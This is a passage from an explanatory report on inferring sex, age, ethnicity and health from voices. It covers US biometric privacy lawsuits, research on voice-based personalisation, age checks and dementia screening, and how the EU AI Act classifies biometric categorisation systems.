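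The campaign got a statement about Spotify's current plans but not the promise it wanted. Relying on public pressure also has a weakness. The campaigners could object because patents are public, but a company that adds voice inference to an existing product may not announce it.

### Drive-through orders in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) is one of the main laws on voice data in the US. It requires companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect certain biometric identifiers, including voiceprints. People can sue for damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

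In 2021 Shannon Carpenter brought a proposed class action against McDonald's over an automated drive-through in Lombard, Illinois. Carpenter alleged that, without consent, its voice assistant collected customers' voiceprints to understand orders and recognise returning customers. The complaint also alleged that the system extracted pitch, volume and duration, and worked out customers' age, gender, accent, nationality and national origin. According to the complaint, McDonald's combined voiceprints with licence plate scans to suggest menu items based on past visits.

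A federal court first sent two of the four claims, about retention policies and related duties, back to state court. In January 2022 Judge Charles Norgle ruled on the other two in *Carpenter v. McDonald's Corporation* (available on FindLaw). He dismissed the claim that McDonald's had disclosed the data, because Carpenter offered no facts to support it, but let the claim about collecting voiceprints go ahead. At that stage he had to assume that the factual allegations were true, and he described the conclusion that McDonald's had collected voiceprints as reasonable "though far from proven".

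Later evidence looked quite different. In its request for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial), McDonald's (2023) said that the assistant turned speech into a sequence of sounds and matched them to menu items, made no attempt to predict age or gender, and couldn't recognise speakers. Carpenter's own expert agreed that it "did not perform speaker recognition". McDonald's had admitted that the patent for the technology mentions accent, gender and age, but said that these were for varying artificial training data.

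The two sides also disagreed about mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a set of numbers that describe the sound in each short slice of speech. Speech recognisers use such numbers to work out words, but other software can use them to recognise speakers. McDonald's argued that recognising a speaker would require a purpose-built program, a model of a known person's speech and a long enough sample. It said that the assistant lacked at least some of these and didn't keep the numbers.

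No court ruled on these arguments, so the case doesn't establish that McDonald's inferred anyone's nationality or made a voiceprint. Jones Day's *McDonald's obtains dismissal after moving for summary judgment on BIPA claims* (2023), an account by the company's own lawyers, reports that the parties agreed to end the case shortly after McDonald's requested summary judgment. Mealey's *Customer, McDonald's* reports that the dismissal was with prejudice, so Carpenter can't bring the same claim again.

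### Is a guess about a group a voiceprint?

BIPA doesn't define "voiceprint". In *Carpenter*, Judge Norgle used a dictionary that defined the word as a pattern that a machine makes by measuring vocal sounds to identify a speaker. The Illinois attorney general's office had already said that a simple recording isn't a voiceprint.

The judge also said that pitch, accent, gender, age and national origin are not voiceprints "individually", because nobody can be uniquely identified from one of them. So a restaurant probably doesn't violate BIPA by guessing that customers are women, or Mexican, if it can't tell one customer from another.

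The word "individually" leaves some room for argument. Suppose that half of the people in a town of 40,000 are female, a quarter are over sixty and one in 100 has a Polish accent. If these traits are independent, 50 people have all three. Inferring all three would narrow a speaker down to that small group but not identify them, although a few more details could.

The underlying measurements could still be a voiceprint. Judge Norgle thought that collecting a voiceprint without consent violates BIPA even if the company never uses it to identify anyone. A company that makes a detailed voice profile just to guess gender could therefore be liable for the profile, though not for the guess.

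The same focus on capability appears in *Delgado v. Meta*. Natalie Delgado, a Facebook user in Illinois, had dictated messages, sent voice recordings and made calls through Meta's services. Meta said it had only recordings and had never used them to identify her. As Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* explains, Judge Susan Illston still denied Meta summary judgment, because there was evidence that Meta could link the recordings to Delgado's identity through accounts and matching systems. The judge declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint.

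The standard comes from *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals case about faces. In a 2025 order in *Delgado*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that Meta had won *Zellmer* because its "face signatures" couldn't identify anyone. In June 2026 Meta asked to appeal the *Delgado* ruling immediately, and MLex's *Meta fails to get quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026) reports that the judge refused in July.

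Audio language models could be vulnerable to legal claims under this approach. A plaintiff could cite the tests in which He and colleagues got GPT-4o to name public figures. But the claim would be equally strong whether the model guessed a customer's ethnicity or only took a burger order. The table compares this approach with the GDPR's special categories.

| What a voice system does | GDPR special category? | Illinois voiceprint? |
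|---|---|---|
| Recognises returning customers by voice | Yes | Yes |
| Labels a customer's ethnic origin | Yes | Not from the label alone |
| Labels a customer "female, 60+" | No | Not from the label alone |
| Keeps a recording linked to an account | Unsettled | Disputed in *Delgado* |

The newest Illinois cases don't fill this gap. In 2026 people sued several AI companies, including Google and Amazon, for allegedly training voice models on their speech without consent. Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026) describes a voiceprint as a combination of physical features, such as pitch and resonance, and habits, such as accent and cadence. The complaint treats accent as something that helps make a person's voice distinctive, not as a clue to where they are from. Mondaq's *From Timeclocks to AI Notetakers* also lists tools that infer emotion from vocal tone among the common targets of BIPA claims.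 Even in those cases, a plaintiff would have to show that the tool captured something that could identify a person, so a guess that someone sounds angry or foreign isn't enough.

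## The claimed benefits: personalisation, age checks and health screening

If inferring an attribute from a voice needs a justification, the usual one is that it helps somebody. Voice systems could understand accents better, address people correctly, suit their manner to the speaker, choose more relevant advertisements, keep children away from adult material and catch illness early. These claims differ a lot in quality, and three questions help to sort them:

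1. Is there evidence that the benefit occurs?
2. Does it depend on the protected attribute, or only on some feature of the sound?
3. Could the system ask instead?

### Understanding accents

Better speech recognition benefits people whose accents recognisers handle badly. In the 2020 audit mentioned earlier, commercial systems made almost twice as many errors for Black American speakers as for white ones. Newer models seem to perform more evenly. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* tested eight speech models on transcribing speech and answering spoken questions, and most did about equally well across accents, genders and age groups. One model, DeSTA2.5, lost the most accuracy on accented speech. The two studies used different speakers and systems, so comparing them can't show how far the gap has closed.

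None of this requires a system to identify where anyone is from. A developer could train one recogniser on many accents, so that it learns the different ways people pronounce "Thursday" and never needs to label the caller. The developer could also build a classifier that labels the clinic's caller "Polish accent" and passes her to a recogniser tuned for Polish speakers. Even this design doesn't need her ethnic origin, only a rough acoustic match that it can discard when the call ends.

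The system can also ask the user to confirm what it heard ("Thursday at ten, is that right?"), which will catch many of its mistakes, whatever caused them.

### Forms of address

Some languages make it hard to be polite without choosing a gender. An assistant speaking English can ask anyone, "Would you like Thursday instead?" In Polish, it would normally begin the question with *Czy chciałaby pani* for a woman and *Czy chciałby pan* for a man. People care about being addressed correctly, and since many audio models are good at distinguishing men's and women's voices in recordings, guessing from the voice would work for most callers.

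A caller's own words are a better guide to which gendered forms to use than the sound of their voice. A Polish woman asking to move an appointment will say *chciałabym* ("I would like") and a man will say *chciałbym*, so an assistant can follow the form the caller uses. This works from a transcript. It also works for a trans woman with a low voice, whom an assistant guessing from pitch might address as a man. If the caller hasn't used a gendered form yet, the assistant can ask *Czy pasuje czwartek?* ("Does Thursday suit?"), which is the same for any gender.

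In other languages, spoken words reveal less about the speaker's gender. The French word for "sorry" is spelled *désolé* for a man and *désolée* for a woman, but both sound the same. In such cases, the assistant could use the title in the clinic's records or ask once how the caller would like to be addressed.

### Benchmarks that reward adaptation

Some researchers want assistants to adapt the content and style of their replies to the speaker. They have built benchmarks that reward models for doing this without being asked.

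*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) tests voice models on sentences spoken in two contrasting ways, and a good model should reply differently to each. In one example, an adult who wants to buy stock gets instructions for opening a brokerage account, while a child who says the same words hears that a parent may need to help. In another, the model suggests tank tops and shorts to a man asking about gym clothes, and sports bras and leggings to a woman. The researchers filtered out sentences whose wording gave the answer away. To score a reply, software first labels the age, gender, emotion and tone in the recordings, and a language model then rates how well the reply fits, from 1 to 5.

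Several other benchmarks have similar tasks. *SD-Eval* (2024) uses 7,303 utterances to test whether replies take account of emotion, accent, age and background sound. *BoSS* (2025) includes a task in which the model infers the speaker's age and adjusts its tone. The scoring instructions in *OSUM-EChat* (2025) favour replies whose tone, form of address and advice suit the user's age, and treat a reply that ignores gender as a failure. *TELEVAL* (2025) uses the voices of children and elderly people to ask questions that an adult could reasonably ask, and expects age-appropriate answers. It is more cautious than the others, describing these tasks as diagnostic and not as a policy for all conversations.

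What these scores measure is whether a reply changes with the voice in the way a judge expects. That isn't the same as helping the speaker. A woman asking about gym clothes may want shorts, and the benchmark has no way of finding out, because all the age and gender items in *ParaS2S* use synthetic voices. Yang and colleagues looked for real recordings in collections such as Common Voice but found too few requests in which age or gender mattered. (Common Voice mostly contains people reading sentences aloud, so it is a poor guide to how often real requests depend on these attributes.)

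Yang and colleagues also used their automatic judge to train a model. Their reinforcement learning method, which has the model try out replies and reinforces the ones that score well, improved scores by about 10% over ordinary training on examples. A model trained this way learns to adjust its replies to a speaker's apparent gender even if nobody mentions gender, which would count as bias in *VIBE*.

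*Personalization Without Stereotyping* avoids this conflict by crediting adaptation only when the user requests it. It names *ParaS2S* and *SD-Eval* as benchmarks that reward adaptation the user didn't request. It also leaves out special treatment for elderly speakers, because deciding what they need would require assumptions about their mental abilities.

In the same study, most of the eight models adapted poorly when they had to infer the speaker's age or gender from the voice, and much better when the prompt stated it. So asking people, or letting them fill in a profile, currently gives better personalisation than inferring these attributes from their voices. But stating the attribute also strengthened the models' stereotypes on questions where it was irrelevant, so asking doesn't remove the risk of stereotyping.

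Often the assistant doesn't need to ask the user's age either. It could tell everyone who wants to buy stock that people under 18 may need a parent to open the account. A child then gets the relevant information, and an adult with a high voice isn't treated as a child.

### Hearing distress

Much of what people want from a sensitive listener is a response to their mood, which a system can give without knowing their age, sex or origin. The benefit could be large, but current systems mostly fail to deliver it. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) had four commercial voice systems play an emergency dispatcher returning a dropped call. The caller was crying but insisted nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs, just as they did with a calm caller.

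Three of the four systems reliably recognised the distress when asked about it directly. Instructions to pay attention to the caller's voice hardly helped, and in 40 further runs a system kept the line open only once. The experiment used synthetic voices and few runs, but the systems failed so consistently that chance is unlikely to explain it. Training a system to act on audible distress would help this caller far more than training it to recognise that she is a woman.

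### Advertising

Spotify's patent shows some commercial interest in basing recommendations on a listener's apparent attributes, but it isn't evidence that listeners would have liked the results.

For personalisation, an inferred attribute is useful only for products aimed at one group, and even there it is a crude guide. In one test from *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, the model has to choose between otherwise identical products, such as a men's and a women's razor, to match the speaker's voice. But a real customer might be buying a razor for her husband. A shop could show her both or ask which she wants, and her past purchases would be a better guide than her pitch. The main advantage of inferring over asking is that people can't decline to answer, which is what the privacy argument objects to.

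### Age checks

Asking users their age is unreliable, because a child who wants to get into an adult service has a reason to lie. The service also needs the user's age itself, because no acoustic feature can stand in for it when a law protects people under 18. Age checks therefore have a much stronger case than personalisation on both points, and that case depends mainly on whether voice age estimation is accurate enough.

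US law gives extra protection to children under 13, and the UK's Online Safety Act requires "highly effective" age checks for content restricted to adults. But none of the laws reviewed in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) sets an acceptable error rate.

The researchers played recordings of American children aged about 5 to 11 to general audio models and asked whether the speaker was over 13, so the right answer was always no. The table shows how often the models answered yes, excluding refusals and failed requests. OpenAI retired GPT-4o Audio Preview before the final tests on the younger group, so it has no results for that group.

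| Recordings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Audio Preview | Nemotron 3 Nano Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–10, scripted, 6 seconds | 3.6% | – | 23.8% |
| Ages 5–10, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 9.5% | – | 39.5% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 30 seconds | 11.6% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Ages 8–11, spontaneous, 6 seconds | 15.5% | 42.5% | 29.7% |

The sound of the voice did help. When Gemini and GPT-4o were given transcripts of the 30-second recordings instead of audio, they estimated that the children were over 13 more than half the time. But their estimates from audio were still poor. On the scripted recordings, Gemini was off by 1.5 years on average, while answering "seven" for every child would have given an average error of 1.1 years.

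A speaker's words can also mislead a model about their age, even when the model hears the voice. Bartelds and colleagues had older-sounding synthetic voices read lines written for a young child. Human listeners thought the voices were about 40 to 85 years old, while OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 gave a child's age in all 40 runs. A 12-year-old might therefore pass an age check by talking like an adult, though the study didn't test that.

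In the first round of tests by Stewart and colleagues, a faulty software library caused some of the worst errors by garbling every recording on its way to Gemini. The model still gave confident answers. It described the children as having mature adult voices, and its age estimates averaged 36.8 years. When the researchers updated the library, the estimate for one seven-year-old dropped from 48 to 7. No error message had appeared, so a company running a real age check could have missed the fault for months.

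Refusals are also a problem. GPT-4o Audio Preview's successor, gpt-audio, refused all 924 times it was asked whether a speaker was over 13. When a model refuses, the product still has to treat the user as either a child or an adult, and this choice can matter more than how accurately the model judges age from a voice. On the six-second recordings, GPT-4o's error rate of 42.5% drops to 14.7% if every missing answer counts as "child" and rises to 80.1% if it counts as "adult".

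A simple precaution is to ask the model both whether the speaker is over 13 and how old they are, and to treat them as over 13 only if it answers yes and estimates an age of at least 13. This brought the error below 3% in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. But every speaker in the study was a child, so a model that called everyone a child would have scored perfectly despite being useless. The study also doesn't show how many adults the rule would turn away.

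### Teenagers and the threshold

The study included no teenagers, who are the hardest cases. It also didn't test a purpose-built age estimator, which might do much better. Stewart and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which human listeners judged the ages of speakers between 5 and 18 from single syllables and were off by about 1.8 years on average. Young voices therefore seem to carry a good deal of information about age.

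The startup Helix (2026) announced $6.2 million in funding in November for software that checks whether a voice belongs to a human. The company is also testing age estimates, according to EconoTimes' *Helix Tests On-Device Voice Checks for Human Verification* (2026). Its check takes four seconds and runs on the user's phone. Helix's chief executive, Alex Oberg, presents the check as a way to meet age rules without giving up privacy. The article gives no error rate for any group, including teenagers.

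Age estimation from faces offers a rough comparison. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) rates age estimation in general as low to medium assurance. It cites tests by NIST, the US standards agency, in which the best face-based systems of 2024 misjudged teenagers' ages by around three to five years on average.

Suppose a voice system's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six years and no bias, so that it guesses too high as often as too low. That amounts to an average error of about 4.8 years, near the top of the range for faces. If someone's real age is *a* and the system admits people whose estimated age is at least *T*, then

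share admitted = 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / 6),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

| Real age | Admitted with a threshold of 18 | Admitted with a threshold of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 25% | 3% |
| 16 | 37% | 7% |
| 20 | 63% | 20% |
| 30 | 98% | 80% |
| 40 | nearly 100% | 99% |

With a threshold of 18, the system lets in 37% of 16-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 25 cuts this to 7%, but then the system stops 80% of 20-year-olds and 20% of 30-year-olds. A higher threshold lets in fewer children but stops more adults, and only a more accurate age estimate can reduce both errors.

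The assumption of no bias is also optimistic, because general audio models tend to guess ages in the middle of the adult range. If a system overestimated the age of 16-year-olds by two years on average, half of them would pass an age check set at 18.

Retries make it easier for a minor to pass an age check. If the errors on separate attempts were independent, a 16-year-old with a 7% chance of passing would have a 29% chance of getting through at least once in five tries. In practice, the errors will be partly the same each time, because someone with a deep voice will have it on every attempt. But Stewart and colleagues found that the errors varied a lot between attempts. In their tests with background noise, Gemini wrongly judged children to be over 13 in 6.1% of its answers, yet 19 of the 28 children passed at least once in 27 attempts, compared with about 23 if the errors had been fully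 independent. A service would have to limit retries, and even then a teenager could play a recording of an adult or use a synthetic voice. Helix's product is meant to tell people from bots, but EconoTimes reports that the company considers it too unreliable at present to detect AI agents during live calls.

A voice check could still be useful as a first filter if adults who fail it have another way to prove their age. They would probably have to show an identity document, so young adults and older adults who sound young would get the least privacy. A service can also avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the protections meant for children, as California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act allows. This option suits a homework assistant better than a gambling site.

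Running the check on the phone would remove the risk that an online service keeps the recordings. Stewart and colleagues discovered that one of the online services they used had been keeping the children's recordings by default, and they had to get the recordings deleted. They were studying child safety and still missed this at first, so an app developer could miss it too.

### Screening for dementia

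In health screening, the system is again meant to detect the protected attribute itself. Asking people may not reveal it, since those in the early stages of dementia often don't realise anything is wrong. A cheap speech test could therefore detect cases that a questionnaire might miss.

*Speech clocks decode dementia phenotypes, social exposome, and biological aging* (Hernandez, Pedraza and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest recent studies, covering 2,928 Spanish-speaking adults in Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Of these, 1,504 were healthy, 1,068 had Alzheimer's disease and most of the rest had a form of frontotemporal dementia. The researchers trained a model to estimate people's ages from recordings of their speech, then subtracted their real ages to get what they call the speech age gap. A 65-year-old whose estimated age is 72 has a gap of seven years.

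Patients had larger gaps than healthy people. The paper's effect sizes imply that a randomly chosen patient would have a larger gap than a randomly chosen healthy person 67% to 88% of the time, depending on the diagnosis. The difference remained when the researchers matched the groups on age, sex and education. It also remained when they left out each country in turn, which is some evidence that the method works beyond the places that supplied the training data.

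The model is too inaccurate to use for age checks. Its average error was 9.04 years, and its root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large mistakes, was 11.05 years. The participants' ages have a standard deviation of about 10.9 years (calculated from the paper's table), so guessing the average age for everyone would have been about as accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the model explained 44% of the variation in age. The researchers mention data augmentation, so they may have measured accuracy on an expanded set with a wider range of ages.

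A clinic using a speech clock doesn't need to infer a patient's real age from their voice, because the gap between the clock's estimate and the real age is meaningful only if the real age is known. The clinic would have to ask for the patient's date of birth or look it up. The study with the most striking headline about inferring age from speech also depends on people stating their age.

Much of the signal is in what people say. The model uses both sound and words, including how much people say and how precise their vocabulary is. Language features separated patients from healthy people better than acoustic features did. Caro, Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking speech biomarkers of Alzheimer's against cognitive and neural measures*, compared 33 Alzheimer's patients with 33 healthy people and found that speech-based classifiers matched or beat ones based on cognitive tests and brain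 scans. The most useful markers were properties of the words people used, such as their length and how common they are. A system that reads only a transcript could pick these up, so keeping raw audio away from a language model wouldn't prevent it from looking for signs of dementia.

Word-based markers, however, work poorly across languages. Pérez-Toro, Ferrante and colleagues tested markers across languages in *Automated Speech Markers of Alzheimer Dementia*, and only speech timing performed consistently. Features based on vocabulary and meaning scored 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This gap is serious because English-speaking groups account for about 70% of publications in the field, according to *Speech timing metrics as cross‐linguistic markers of Alzheimer's and cognitive decline* (Garcia, 2026). The clinic's Polish caller speaks English as a second language, so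 she may pause and choose simple words for reasons unrelated to her memory.

Schooling could cause similar errors. In the speech clock study, education affected the speech measures more than any other background factor, and people who had lived in harder social circumstances had larger gaps. Hardship may age people faster, but the gaps may also partly reflect a lack of schooling that the model counts as ageing. These explanations are hard to separate in a study that recorded people at a single point in time.

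That design also means the study doesn't show whether a large gap predicts dementia in someone who is still well. Only 24 participants had mild cognitive impairment, the group that early screening would most need to find. In Live Science's *Your voice may reveal how fast you're aging*, Adolfo García, a co-author of the study, describes existing ageing clocks as expensive, invasive or difficult to repeat, and argues that "all of these limitations can be overcome with speech". He may be right about the cost, but he is also an author of the other three dementia studies described here, so the method still needs testing by people who didn't develop it.

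### A test and a flag

All of this evidence concerns people who agreed to a test. Someone who books a speech test at a memory clinic knows what it is for, completes set tasks in good conditions and can discuss the result with a doctor. In Caro and colleagues' study, for example, people said as many words of a given kind as they could, which is unlike how people speak when they reschedule an appointment. Hernandez and colleagues write that their method needs validation in natural conversation.

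Suppose a company ignored this and ran a dementia detector on every call to the clinic, and the detector worked as well on the phone as in the laboratory, with 80% sensitivity and specificity.

| | Memory clinic | Ordinary calls |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with dementia | 500 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 16 |
| False flags | 100 | 196 |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 8% |

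About four in five of the detector's flags are correct at the memory clinic, but if the same detector were used on callers, about twelve in thirteen of its flags would be wrong. The callers also wouldn't know they had been flagged, so they couldn't mention that they had a cold or were speaking their second language. The flag might also reach an insurer before it reached a doctor.

Companies are already exploring flags like this. EconoTimes reports that Helix is running pilots to see whether a voice can show signs of distress or intoxication, and that Zeel, a company that sends providers to people's homes, uses Helix's tool in checks on those providers. The article doesn't link Zeel to the pilots. If an employer used such a flag, a worker whose speech is slurred by a past stroke could be mistaken for drunk and lose a shift.

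Some signs justify an immediate response. If a caller is gasping for breath, the assistant should ask whether they need an ambulance, which it can do without diagnosing them or storing anything. Dementia isn't urgent in this way, so the clinic could instead offer a memory test to every patient over 65 who calls to book an appointment. That would include patients whose speech sounds normal, and anyone could decline.

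## Biometric categorisation under the EU AI Act

A company that ran a dementia detector on every call to the clinic would have to comply with the EU AI Act as well as data protection law. The Act bans systems for inferring race from a voice, imposes safety requirements on systems for inferring health or ethnic origin, and requires little more than a notice for systems that infer sex or age. Which of these rules apply to a product depends largely on two definitions.

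### What counts as biometric categorisation

Under Article 3(34), personal data are biometric if they result from "specific technical processing" of bodily or behavioural characteristics. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* list voice as a behavioural characteristic, along with gait and typing rhythm. A stored recording of the clinic's caller may not be biometric data yet, because nobody has extracted anything from it. Once an encoder turns it into vectors that contain information about her sex and accent, those vectors are probably biometric data, as long as someone could identify her.

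According to the guidelines, a system that infers emotions from the content of a written text isn't using biometric data, and the same reasoning should apply to other inferences. So these rules cover an assistant that guesses a caller's ethnic origin from her accent, but not one that guesses it from the vocabulary in a transcript. This is a bit odd, because words are better evidence than sound for some attributes, such as income.

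Article 3(40) defines biometric categorisation systems as AI systems "for the purpose of assigning natural persons to specific categories" using biometric data. The categories can be anything from eye colour to age group. The definition excludes a function that is "ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons".

A function must meet both halves of this exception. It is ancillary if it can't work without the main service and the company hasn't built it in just to get around the Act. The European Commission gives the example of filters that analyse a shopper's face or body to show how a product would look on them. The closest audio equivalent might be a voice changer in a game that measures the pitch of a player's voice before shifting it.

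Targeted advertising doesn't meet both conditions. The Commission gives the example of a social media platform that infers users' political orientation from their photos to send them political messages. The inference may be ancillary to the advertising, but it isn't technically necessary.

Because the exception is part of the definition, a function that qualifies falls outside the ban, the high-risk category for biometric categorisation and the duty to notify people. Companies therefore have a strong reason to claim the exception.

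### The ban

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has banned biometric categorisation when all five of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places the system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. It is a biometric categorisation system.
3. It categorises people individually.
4. It does so based on their biometric data.
5. The aim is to work out their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, sexual orientation, sex life or trade union membership.

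The first condition covers both the company that sells a system and the clinic that uses it. Selling online access counts as placing a system on the market, and a company that builds a system for its own use puts it into service.

The third condition leaves out systems that assess a group as a whole without looking at individuals. The Future of Privacy Forum also treats "attribute estimation", meaning software that counts people by age, gender or ethnicity, as left out. That seems to be a misreading, because the European Commission lists attribute estimation as an example of individual categorisation. The Commission's view makes more sense, because software would have to label each caller before it could report that 12% of yesterday's callers were Black.

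The fifth condition is a closed list, so the ban doesn't cover similar attributes that aren't on it. The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that "claims to be capable of deducing an individual's race from their voice". The word "claims" means that a vendor can't escape the ban by showing that its product doesn't work. There is so little evidence that machines can infer race or sexual orientation from a voice that most such products may not work. Sorting people by skin or eye colour is allowed because it records a visible feature without inferring a race from it.

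The ban has no exception for consent, whereas under the GDPR explicit consent can make it lawful to infer someone's racial origin. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible conflict, because the AI Act is not supposed to affect the GDPR. But the GDPR only permits such inferences under strict conditions and doesn't require them, so a company can obey both laws by not building the system. The Commission also thinks the ban narrows what data protection law would otherwise allow.

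The Act makes an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets. Its main use is to check that training data represent all groups, although police can also use it, for example to sort images when trying to identify victims. The Act as a whole also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, systems used only for defence or national security, and people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

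Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. The higher figure normally applies, so the limit is 7% for a company with turnover above €500 million. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

The Act contains the list of attributes and the dataset exception, but the examples come from the Commission's guidelines, which aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

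### The high-risk tier

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that are high-risk but not banned. Point 1(b) covers systems intended for biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission takes that phrase to mean the GDPR's special categories. The Act's ban already covers most of those, so the main ones left are ethnic origin, genetic data and health.

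To fall under this point, a system must take in biometric data and infer the sensitive attribute from it. One of the Commission's examples is software that analyses how patients walk and sorts them by the stage of a disease. A dementia detector that analysed the sound of people's speech would be very similar. One that read only transcripts would escape point 1(b), even though many of the best dementia markers are in the words. (It might still be high-risk as a medical device.)

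The high-risk duties also include assessing risks and using suitable data. The exemption for narrow or preparatory work doesn't apply to systems that profile people, and sorting callers by health looks a lot like profiling. Mills cites a Commission estimate that, for certain high-risk systems, compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 each. That is a small sum for a large company but could be a serious expense for a start-up.

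The Commission's draft places age and gender outside point 1(b) because they aren't special categories under the GDPR. Its examples include a system that infers customers' gender from how they type and uses it for personalised advertising, and age estimation that keeps minors away from betting sites. Neither example involves voices, but the Commission's reason applies equally to them.

### Race or ethnic origin?

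Whether a product infers race or ethnic origin can determine whether the Act bans it or only regulates it. But the Act doesn't define either term, and the GDPR groups them as "racial or ethnic origin".

Even regulators blur the distinction between race and ethnic origin. The English version of *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, has "ethnicity" in its list of banned inferences where the Act has "race". That wording would extend the ban to ethnic origin, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's draft. The draft treats ethnic origin as a core part of the high-risk tier and gives the example of airport cameras that infer passengers' ethnic origin.

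"Black" and "white" are racial categories and "Polish" is an ethnic one, but "Arab", "Roma" and "South Asian" are harder to classify. The seven groups in the GPT-4o experiment described earlier include both racial and ethnic labels, such as "White" and "Hispanic, Latino or Spanish". A vendor could also rename a category, for example from "Black" to "West African heritage".

The purpose of the ban supports a broad reading of "race". In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission justifies the ban partly with the example of someone who can't get a service because a system has assigned them a race. A system that labels someone Roma can cause the same harm. The Commission also warns companies not to evade the Act's rules on emotion recognition by calling an emotion an "attitude", and the same reasoning would apply to a company that called a race something else.

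The text supports a narrow reading. Legislators copied much of the GDPR's list into the ban but left out ethnic origin. On that reading, point 1(b) would cover ethnic origin instead. A company facing a fine of 7% of turnover should also be able to tell from the text what the law forbids.

The narrow reading is probably right, but the result shouldn't depend on what a vendor calls its categories. A classifier that sorts callers into groups people ordinarily regard as races is probably banned, while one that tells Poles from Ukrainians probably isn't. Many products would fall between these two, and a cautious company would avoid them until the Court of Justice settles the question.

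### The case for including sex and age

Critics of the Commission's approach can point out that equality law protects people against discrimination by sex and age. Point 1(b) refers to attributes that are "sensitive or protected", and "protected" could easily include these. The Commission uses the word in this sense in its 2025 guidelines when it mentions characteristics protected under non-discrimination law. In its May 2026 draft, it says that inaccurate biometric identification can discriminate by age and gender, among other grounds.

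The Commission bases its narrower reading of point 1(b) on recital 54, an explanatory passage in the Act that it says ties the point to the GDPR's special categories. A recital can't override the text of a law, but it is a reasonable guide when the text is ambiguous, so the Commission is probably right about what the Act means.

The Act is strictest about attributes such as religion and sexual orientation, for which a voice is poor evidence. It is much more lenient about sex, the attribute that audio models infer best. This policy is harder to defend because accurate inference makes it easier to treat men and women differently.

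Future of Privacy Forum reports that in 2021 the EU's data protection authorities called for a broader restriction, a general ban on using AI to recognise human features, including voices, in publicly accessible spaces. The ban would presumably have covered an advertising screen that guesses a passer-by's sex from their voice.

The best argument for leaving out age is that high-risk duties would make age checks more expensive, including some that protect children. This doesn't justify leaving out sex. A better argument for that is that guessing a caller's sex often does little harm, and the Act separately regulates some of the more harmful uses. For example, a system for selecting job applicants is high-risk under the employment section of Annex III whether or not it infers their sex.

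### Dates and the duty to inform people

Duties for the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment adopted that year, postponed them to 2 December 2027. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), one reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026.

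The delay makes the line between race and ethnic origin even more important for now. If the narrow reading is right, the ban does not cover a company selling a voice classifier for ethnic origin. The high-risk duties will not apply to the company until December 2027, though it still has to follow the GDPR.

The guidelines on high-risk systems also appear to be unfinished. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) both report that the Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. As of early December 2026, there was no sign of a final version, so the treatment of age and gender could still change.

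Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required organisations that use biometric categorisation or emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The only exception is for systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) say that people must get clear and accessible information no later than their first exposure.

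The duty to notify people falls on the clinic, not on the company that sold it the system. *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, allows a written notice, an icon, a spoken notice or a combination. On a phone call, the notice would have to be spoken before the analysis starts. AKOS adds that the organisation has to explain how the system works but not its reason for using it, although data protection law may require that too.

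It is less clear whether the duty covers systems that infer only sex or age. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the final guidelines describe the systems covered by Article 50(3) as high-risk unless they are banned. This is hard to reconcile with the May draft, in which a system that sorts customers by gender does biometric categorisation but isn't high-risk. AKOS lists sorting people into age groups as an example of biometric categorisation. Article 50(3) itself supports including sex and age, because it applies to biometric categorisation in general and doesn't mention sensitive attributes.

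On that reading, the clinic must tell callers if software labels them "female, 60+". The Act doesn't give callers a right to refuse the analysis, and a caller's husband talking in the background may never hear the notice.

### Six voice systems

The table applies these rules to six systems, assuming people in the EU use them. "Settled" means the answer follows fairly directly from the Act's text.

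| System | Banned? | High-risk? | Notice required? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race classifier | Yes | Ban applies instead | Ban applies instead | Settled, except for borderline labels |
| Adverts chosen by apparent gender | No | No | Yes | High-risk answer rests on draft guidelines |
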